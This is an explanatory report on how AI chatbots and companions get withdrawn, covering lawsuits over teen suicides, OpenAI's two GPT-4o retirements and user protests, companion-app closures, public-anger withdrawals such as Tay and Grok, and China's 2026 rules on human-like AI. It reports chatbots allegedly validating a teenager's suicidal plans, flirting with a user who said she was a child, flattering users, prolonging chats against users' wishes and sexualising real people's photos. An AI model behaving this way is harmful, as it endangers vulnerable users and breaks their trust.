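Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, at age 14. He had talked at length with chatbots on Character.ai and, according to his mother's lawsuit, felt he had fallen in love with one. Garcia sued the company and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The suit alleged that Character.ai neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports.

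On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the organisations representing them, says that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. The family also claimed that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). So the case partly concerns the smallest kind of switch-off decision, which is whether to end a session. (The model involved was GPT-4o.)

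On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards that it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But the company contested the family's claim. In November 2025 it told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

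In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee. On 29 October Character.ai announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit in stages. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* explains that these users could still make images and reread their old conversations.

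Teenagers using Character.ai had almost four weeks to prepare, while Moxie's owners had expected only days. Even so, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.ai, complained that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. She welcomed the ban as a "good first step", so she wanted the company to end the chats more carefully, not to keep them going.

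In January 2026 Character.ai and Google agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). The judge dismissed her case, with 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

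Families have kept suing since then. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued OpenAI over his death. They want the company to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Theirs was one of five private complaints against OpenAI that week, and eight state attorneys general also sued, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

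| Family's case | Filed | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.ai and Google | October 2024 | Settled; the judge dismissed the case in January 2026 |
| Raine against OpenAI | August 2025 | Still in progress in March 2026 |
| Habib against OpenAI | October 2026 | Recently filed |
| Emma's parents against Google | November 2026 | Recently filed |

### How far did the families cause the change?

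The order of events makes the families look decisive, though Garcia's lawsuit alone was not enough. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) places Character.ai's age limit after "high-profile youth suicides and tearful testimony by parents in Congress", but the company kept open-ended chat for teenagers for a full year after Garcia sued.

By October 2025, Character.ai also faced pressure from regulators and journalists. The FTC was questioning it and six other firms about how their chatbots affected children. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a bot on the platform modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child. Character.ai cited recent news reports and questions from regulators when explaining its decision to ban children from talking to its chatbots.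 Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to both lawmakers' pressure and the lawsuits.

A company that says it is responding to a regulator may be responding indirectly to parents, because families influenced the regulators. Bereaved parents' stories helped bring about hearings in Congress, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits led California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety.

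Like Character.ai, OpenAI was sued by a bereaved family and questioned by the FTC, but it chose parental controls and other safeguards over a ban on minors. A ban may have been easier for Character.ai to accept because teenagers made up only about a tenth of its users and it had a worse record with them. The two firms are very different, so the comparison is weak evidence. The families probably started the process that led to Character.ai's ban, but the timing of the ban probably owed more to attention from regulators and the press.

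This pressure did not necessarily distort the decision. A company that ignores harm to its users sets its threshold for switching a system off far too high, because it leaves most of H, the size of the harm, out of its calculation. Damages make the company pay for some of that harm, which moves its threshold closer to a neutral decider's. They have this effect only if the chatbot contributed to the death, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case and which the Garcia settlement left undecided.

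Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common the harm is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of two million teenagers would lose 1 unit of value from a ban, and that a death counts as a loss of 1 million units. A neutral decider would impose the ban if it prevented more than two deaths. The decider can learn from the lawsuits that some teenagers died after using a chatbot, but not how many of them would have lived without it. The lawsuits also leave out deaths that no family connected with a chatbot, and any teenagers a chatbot helped through a bad night.

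The teenagers who lost something in the ban were also badly placed to object. A bereaved parent can hire a lawyer and speak to a Senate subcommittee, but a 15-year-old who liked talking to an invented character before bed has no comparable way to be heard and might be too embarrassed to try. Teenagers' losses could easily be missing from V, even if the ban was right.

The families' lawsuits also added to the financial trouble of Character.ai, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company said that legal costs had contributed but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Character.ai warned that it would wind down the platform for everyone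 if no suitable buyer appeared.

On 2 December 2026 the company announced that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the platform with a bid worth over $32 million and would keep it running. The sale still needs a judge's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. More than 2.1 million US accounts have a stated age under 18, according to court documents cited in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Teenagers who have been rereading their old chats could therefore lose them too, unless they export them first.

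The sale may delay or reduce any compensation other families receive. Character.ai hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve the remaining claims against it, including private lawsuits and state investigations. Adults will probably still be able to talk to its characters, so the families' campaign has so far removed one group of users without shutting the system down.

### A decider's own relatives

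Much less is known about whether relatives influence the people who make these decisions at work. An executive may discuss a planned shutdown at dinner, but the conversation leaves no public record, and the executive has little reason to mention it later. One report from OpenAI's 2023 board crisis describes a colleague's wife pleading with a director to reverse his position, though she was not his relative. A single plea during a crisis can't show how often relatives try to sway such decisions or whether they succeed.

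## What happens when a company withdraws a model its users are attached to?

When a company withdraws a model that many people are attached to, users object publicly, and researchers have collected tens of thousands of these objections. Relatives' pleas to a decider, by contrast, are made in private and can't be counted. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in 2025, restored within days, and withdrew again in 2026. Two smaller cases, both involving companion apps, came before it.

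### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and objected that the app did not check users' ages. The same month, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in Italy and elsewhere. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the order had not caused the change, so any link between the two is inferred from their timing.

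According to the case study that Lai discusses, users who mourned their companions also treated the change as a moral wrong rather than a product update, and argued over whether the company or the user should control such a relationship. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, summarise a Harvard Business School study that helps explain why users felt so strongly. About 37% of the Replika users in that study described their companion as a partner. Users rated the relationship as more satisfying than their close friendships, and only relationships with close family scored higher.

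In late March Luka restored erotic role-play for users who had joined before February and withheld it from everyone who joined later. Newcomers were unlikely to grieve for a feature they had never had. But this compromise did not protect any fragile users who had joined early, who were among the people the Italian authority was worried about.

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, studied how its users experienced the closure. According to Lai's account of the study, some users described it as a deletion, some as a departure and some as a death. Users who saw their companion as an idea or a personality that could move tried to recreate it on another service, while those who felt that it existed only inside Soulmate mourned it as gone for good.

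Lai connects this to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". Unhappy customers can either leave or stay and complain. Soulmate's users could only leave, because the service was ending. When GPT-4o disappeared, the company and the app were still there, so ChatGPT's users could complain, but many felt they could not leave because they believed their companion could not exist anywhere else. One wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

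### The first withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 without a notice period. As part of the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. According to Willison (2025), a programmer's blog that covered the launch, the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and the user's old GPT-4o chats then opened in the new model.

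Many Reddit users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Some had lost a way of working, and others wrote as if they were grieving a death. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. But part of the anger was probably about a fault. The automatic switch that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer broke for part of the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces.

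On 8 August Altman held a question-and-answer session about GPT-5 on Reddit, and users filled it with complaints about the new model's tone and performance, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. He told them that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying customer had it back in the menu by default, but people on the free plan did not get it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

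Although OpenAI quickly reversed the withdrawal, Altman conceded only that it had been too abrupt. He called it a mistake to have "suddenly" withdrawn models that people depended on in their work, but he did not say that OpenAI would keep GPT-4o for good.

Five days before the launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models from Anthropic, Platformer reported. Anthropic had announced the retirement in May and cut off access two months later. The mourners gave eulogies and performed a ritual to resurrect the model, but Anthropic did not bring it back. The reaction was milder than the one to GPT-4o's withdrawal, but far fewer people had used Claude 3, so the notice period may have had little to do with the difference.

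OpenAI backed down again in September 2025, this time over a feature. After complaints, it cancelled its plan to remove Standard Voice Mode, the older of two ways to talk to ChatGPT aloud, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*. The organisers of a petition, *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode*, credited their own efforts for the reversal and asked OpenAI to commit to keeping the feature permanently.

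### Rerouting and the second withdrawal

By then OpenAI was restricting GPT-4o in a less visible way. On 2 September 2025 it announced a router that could pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users noticed that answers in emotional conversations no longer seemed to come from GPT-4o. Wu records that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models mid-chat.

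Rerouting switched GPT-4o off only in the conversations that OpenAI considered most delicate. This precaution was much narrower than retiring the model, but it set off new protests because those were the conversations that attached users cared about most. Rerouting also hid the substitution from people who believed they were talking to a particular companion. Users no longer had to ask for the model's return, so their new petition asked OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes the petition.

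The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) lists several assurances from the autumn that users took as promises. According to the campaign, Altman said on a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", and a spokesperson said in late November that there was no schedule for removing it from ChatGPT. The press release is openly partisan and offers no direct evidence for its accusation that OpenAI had planned the removal all along. But if the quotations are accurate, users had good reason to feel misled in January.

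On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The company said that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users had 15 days' notice, which was more than in August but arguably not "plenty".

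The campaign disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that OpenAI had divided by all its users, about 800 million by the campaign's estimate, although most were on the free plan and could not select GPT-4o. On that estimate, 0.1% is 800,000 people. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, also says the figure could represent hundreds of thousands of people. These users paid at least $20 a month and had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat.

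The denominator matters a good deal. If one user in twenty paid (a made-up figure), the same people would be 2% of those who could have chosen the model. OpenAI's number is still useful for judging how many people would lose something, but less useful for judging how popular GPT-4o would have been if the company had left it as easy to find as its successors.

OpenAI gave no safety reason in the announcement that it was withdrawing GPT-4o. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials said in internal meetings that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

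If this account is right, users could respond to only part of the case for retiring GPT-4o. They answered the claim that few people used the model, but could not weigh a risk that OpenAI had not mentioned.

### The campaign since February

The campaign called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 13 February. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that some users in China, who reach ChatGPT through private networks because the country blocks it, had written to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although business and university customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

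Two weeks later, more than thirty people brought several hundred paper cranes to a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, 量子位 reports. In May, fans paid for a video on a Times Square screen to mark the model's second birthday, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* (2026).

The campaigners' requests have changed since the first withdrawal. At first they wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. In February 2026 a new petition asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, and said OpenAI should at least promise not to delete them. On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed an archive policy under which OpenAI would publish the weights of retired models but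 keep its training data and methods secret.

量子位 presents this as a story of people asking for less and less. They are asking OpenAI for less service, since publishing the model's weights costs much less than running it for years, but this modest-sounding request would end the company's power to switch the model off. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT and withdraw it again later, but it could never recall published weights. The coalition argues that the danger is small because OpenAI's own 2024 assessment rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. None of those categories covers the harm in the lawsuits, which concern what the model said to distressed people.

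Publishing the weights also seems to have less support than bringing the model back. The main petition to keep GPT-4o available, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, while the February petition for the weights had 472. Signing takes little effort and the older petition had a long head start, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference in support. As of 11 October, OpenAI had not replied to the campaign's requests and planned to shut down the earliest version of GPT-4o still available to programmers on 23 October.

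### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai's study covers only English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the backlash. Users who had a relationship with the model and users who depended on it for work both described a loss that a better model would not make up for. A creative professional called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another user regretted not getting to say goodbye to Hugh, their "emotional support cryptid".

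Lai suspected that private grievances like these turned into a collective protest because users had lost a choice. Lai tested this with a word search that scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly the writer described that loss; words such as "forced" scored 3. A separate search marked posts that used the language of rights, consent and having a say.

Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice and in 14.9% of the rest, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that scored 2 or 3, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). But the ratio for the language of grief and friendship in those posts was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), so it may have been no more common there than elsewhere.

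This fits the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people push back hardest when someone openly takes a freedom away. However, the evidence is thin, because only 72 posts scored 2 or 3. Rights language was as rare in the 41 posts that scored 2 as in the whole sample, so the effect comes almost entirely from the 31 that scored 3, 16 of which contained it. Some of the association also comes from an overlap in meaning between the two measures. Lai used separate word lists for them, but a person who complains that OpenAI forced a change on them is already close to claiming a right to refuse.

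The study can't show that users who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance, though the campaign cited these figures as proof. Every post in the study already carried the campaign's hashtag, and Lai describes the results as associations, not causes.

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the 57,419 posts that were clear enough. About 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

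Nearly half of the posts made a demand, and many made more than one.

| Demand | Share of the posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its changes and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop rerouting and other changes to how the model behaves | 20.8% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising people who use AI this way | 12.9% |
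| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 3.5% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% |

The most common demand concerned OpenAI's conduct, and 15,947 posts contained demands but no request for the model back. Only 5,132 requested access alone. Restoring the model without explaining anything would therefore have left many demands unmet, at least among people who posted under this hashtag.

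Wu's percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. One human reader agreed moderately well with the majority of five language models about the reasons in 200 posts, but Wu had not yet run the same check on the demands. The people who posted ten times were also not a representative sample of GPT-4o users, since users who didn't mind moving to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

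Both studies leave little doubt that attachment was real and common among the protesters. They also suggest that the way OpenAI acted caused some of the anger. In the threshold model, that part of the anger belongs to S, the social cost, and OpenAI could have lowered it by giving more notice or a franker explanation. Neither would have changed V, the value users lost with the model itself.

### Were the newer models less empathetic?

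How much users lost depends on how good the replacement was. Many users said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 conversations scripted by a clinical psychologist. In one, a lonely retiree came to depend on the chatbot, and in another, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. Each model went through each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated system scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

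| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was clearly better than GPT-4o at noticing that someone was in danger, and somewhat worse at withholding advice that a professional should give. In the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

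Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in caution as a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes produced a strikingly good reply that people remembered. This explanation doesn't fit their own data well, because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores for o4-mini varied most of all, yet users didn't become devoted to it. They reply that few people chatted with o4-mini, which is reasonable but leaves the idea untested.

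The test has more serious weaknesses as a refutation of the protesters. It used GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller models of its generation, whereas OpenAI was steering the paying customers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 to GPT-5.2. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to show. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked it against human experts. The scripted user said the same thing whatever the chatbot replied, but the protesters were describing months of conversations in which each side had adapted to the other.

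OpenAI treated the loss of warmth as real, saying that users' feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it had also listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some of what users missed may have been something it meant to reduce. The test is better evidence about the risks of keeping GPT-4o. It gives some support to the view that keeping the model harmed people in crisis, who were badly placed to notice what it had missed.

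### Why did the second withdrawal hold?

Many things had changed between the two attempts.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| GPT-4o's place in ChatGPT | The default model | An option in a submenu for paying users |
| Share of users choosing it each day | Not published | 0.1%, according to OpenAI |
| The replacement | GPT-5, partly broken on its first day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth |
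| Lawsuits over harm to users | The Raine family sued 19 days later | Thirteen, which a California judge had combined |
| Outcome | Back within days for paying users | OpenAI did not reverse it |

In Wu's data, posting under the hashtag was highest around the retirement in February, above its peak the previous August. The two peaks aren't strictly comparable, because the hashtag was new in August and many people complained without using it. Even so, a decline in protest is not a good explanation for OpenAI's firmness.

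OpenAI said that GPT-4o's replacements had improved and that usage had moved to them. But the company's earlier decisions partly caused the fall in usage. After August, free users could not choose GPT-4o, paying users had to look for it, and the router sent some of their most personal conversations to other models. The remaining 0.1% were the people who had put up with all of this. Their share was probably so low both because most people had stopped caring about GPT-4o and because OpenAI had made it steadily harder to use.

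Restoring GPT-4o may have mattered more than the 15 days' notice. By giving in to the first backlash, OpenAI gave its users six more months with the model while it improved the alternatives. People who needed GPT-4o for work had time to switch, which was one of the reasons they had given for wanting it back. The users who remained were fewer and, on average, more attached. The delay therefore made the second backlash easier to withstand, though nobody has shown that OpenAI planned it this way.

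The lawsuits probably made OpenAI less willing to keep the model, but this too is partly inference. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* mentions the thirteen cases alongside the Wall Street Journal's account of the company's safety worries. That account says officials discussed harmful outcomes, but not that the lawsuits decided the matter, and OpenAI could have worried about harm to its users even if no one had sued.

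Revenue is the least documented factor. TechRepublic connects the August reversal with cancelled subscriptions, but OpenAI has not published how many people cancelled then or in February. If 800,000 people were each paying $20 a month in February and all of them left, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month, which is a rough upper limit. Some paid more, but many must have stayed. OpenAI could not have made even this rough estimate in August, because it had removed the default model for everyone at once and did not know who would leave.

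In the threshold model, V had probably fallen by February, because fewer people used GPT-4o and the alternatives were better. OpenAI's estimate of pH, the average harm from leaving the model on, had probably risen. Either change would have made a neutral decider more willing to retire it. S may have fallen too, but the other changes could explain the decision without it, so OpenAI's refusal to back down is not good evidence that the company had become less sensitive to public pressure.

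The August reversal is harder to judge. If OpenAI learned from the protests that people relied on GPT-4o far more than it had realised, it was right to raise its estimate of V and restore the model. If it already thought GPT-4o unsafe and restored it to stop cancellations, pressure from customers distorted the decision, and vulnerable users bore the risk for another six months. Altman's public remarks fit the first reading. The reported safety discussions concern the 2026 decision, and no published evidence shows what officials believed about the model's risks when they restored it.

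OpenAI is now retiring ChatGPT's older voice modes in the same way it retired GPT-4o. In both cases an earlier attempt failed after complaints, and the company tried again about a year later with a month's notice, a new replacement and a low usage figure. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would retire both Standard and Advanced voice on 11 December and leave only a newer system, GPT-Live. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) reports the company's statement that virtually all voice users had already switched. A "small but vocal" group has objected on Reddit and X, according to TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me*.

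## When do the public and governments get a system switched off?

Public anger usually pushes companies to switch a system off, whereas GPT-4o's defenders were users who wanted to keep it. The anger can come from people who have never used the system but have seen something it produced, and companies have sometimes given in within days. A government can go further because it can change what every company in the country may offer. In the summer of 2026, new Chinese rules led three large chatbot apps to close a feature that many of their users loved.

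### Withdrawals after public anger

| System | Time from release to withdrawal | What people objected to | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot (March 2016) | About 16 hours | Racist and sexist posts | Tay itself, briefly and by accident, a week later; a more cautious successor, Zo, in December 2016 |
| England's A-level grading formula (August 2020) | Four days | Grades below those that teachers had proposed | Exams, in 2022; the formula never returned |
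| Galactica, Meta's science model (November 2022) | Two days | Invented facts and references | The public demo never returned |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini (February 2024) | Three weeks | Historically absurd images and refusals to show white people | The feature, from August 2024, for paying users first |
| Meta's own AI-run profiles (September 2023) | About 15 months | Fake people with invented identities | Meta kept the tools for users to make their own characters |
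| Editing photos of people with Grok on X (December 2025) | About three weeks, in stages | Sexualised images of real women and children | Most image editing continued, with limits |

England's formula used ordinary statistics, not machine learning. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel exams, so the exam regulator calculated A-level grades, which decide university places, mainly from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. The formula gave more weight to teachers' grades in very small classes, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes. Students protested outside the education ministry, and the government gave students the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

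Meta closed Galactica's public website but left the model's weights available to download, so the people who had exposed the demo's faults could still run the model themselves. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as requests for German soldiers in the Second World War.

Meta's AI-run profiles were on Instagram and Facebook for more than a year and drew little notice. Then, in the last days of 2024, an executive told a newspaper about the company's plans for many more AI characters. People went looking, found the old profiles, and were appalled by one that presented itself as a Black queer mother. Meta deleted the profiles within about a week of the interview. Almost the only thing that had changed since the profiles' release was how many people knew about them.

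The social network X restricted its built-in chatbot, Grok, more slowly. After X added an easy way to edit any posted photo, users had Grok undress women and, in some cases, children in pictures. X first limited image generation on the site to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and in mid-January 2026 X said it would stop the chatbot from putting real people in revealing clothing.

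### Does anger follow the size of the harm?

Anger does not seem to follow harm closely. Grok's image editing harmed identifiable people, including children, yet Tay and Galactica were withdrawn much faster for far less serious harm. Tay's posts, for example, were vile, but anyone could ignore them.

Less than two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica demo, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references, and kept it online. The outcomes differed partly because Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who could spot a false reference in their own field at once and were angry to find one. OpenAI made smaller promises about ChatGPT to a much wider audience, and many people found it useful. So V, the value lost in a switch-off, was probably also larger for ChatGPT, and visibility can't explain the whole difference.

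A large harm can last for years if its victims don't know about one another. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people on welfare. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and treated any mismatch with their reported earnings as a debt. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and the government stopped the averaging only in November 2019, under pressure from a court case. People had complained from the start, but each received a separate letter, and many assumed the mistake was their own. In contrast, England's students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected.

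These cases suggest that a harm angers people quickly when a stranger can judge it from a single screenshot, or when many victims discover it together. The speed of a withdrawal also depends on how much the decision-maker has to give up. Tay and the Galactica demo earned no money, and England's government already had teachers' grades to use in place of the algorithm's, but ending Robodebt meant giving up revenue that the government had counted on. These cases are also famous, and cases where public anger changed nothing are much harder to find in the record.

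In the threshold model, anger of this kind makes S negative. If the formula in England was as unfair as its critics believed, the anger did not distort the decision. Anger may have been most of the reason Meta removed its profiles, since the company had been content to leave them up until people noticed.

### China's rules on human-like AI

Officials can also act before a scandal forces them to. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally, and invited comments until 25 January (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft a significant expansion of China's AI governance, and said its impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

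Five bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026: the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 15 July. The full text, which the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), differs from the draft in several ways that matter to users.

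| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force from 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that interact with people emotionally | Those that do so continuously; customer service, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's explicit consent | No virtual partners or relatives at all; under 14, other human-like services need a guardian's consent |
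| Older people | No imitation of a user's relatives | No such ban |
| A user who talks of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Chat history | Users may delete it | Users may copy or delete it |
| Penalties | Warnings and suspension of the service | The same, plus fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

The rules on children became stricter, while those on older people became looser. The comment period may have led to some of these changes, but nobody has published evidence of who asked for which changes.

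Adults may still have AI partners. Article 8 forbids providers from indulging users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Article 19 requires a service to stop when the user asks to leave and bars it from prolonging the conversation. This would outlaw the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular companion apps. Article 22 requires a safety assessment when a service launches or adds features, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

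The largest fine is about $30,000, which would hardly affect a company the size of ByteDance, so the power to stop a service is a more serious threat.

Officials presented the rules as prevention. NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes an article that Wang Jiang, head of a Chinese internet research institute, wrote for the regulator. Wang argued that long exposure to AI companions can cause addiction, draw people away from others, and weaken their ability to handle disagreement. Academics interviewed for ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that suicides among young Americans who had used chatbots also influenced the debate in China.

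Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of a chat app called Zhumengdao in June 2025 over suggestive content that harmed minors. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線* reports that Shanghai authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI characters that broke the rules by late June 2026.

### Why the companies closed the feature

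ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are China's two most popular AI apps. Both let users create characters with a personality, a picture and a voice, as did Tencent's Yuanbao. Tencent removed its characters on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove theirs by 15 July.

The rules did not require this. A company could have barred minors from romantic characters, added the reminders, and kept the feature for adults. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that users proposed similar measures, such as identity checks or a paid version. The companies also did not have to wait for permission. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026), a commentary on the closures, points out that companies do the safety assessment themselves and file it with the authorities.

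The best account of the companies' reasons comes from a ByteDance employee quoted in *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (刘, 任 and 陈, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper the Economic Observer. The employee called the new rules the direct cause. Users had made a vast number of characters for all kinds of purposes, and the company could not check them all before and during use. Some users had even talked a language-practice tutor into a romance. Overall, closing the whole feature was the cheapest way to avoid the risk. This also explains why the companies removed characters meant for study or work, which the rules exempt.

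A moderator can check a video once, but a character produces new content in every conversation. The companies also had little guidance. Lv reports that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards, so a redesign might have turned out not to meet them. It is still unclear what counts as continuing emotional interaction, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*.

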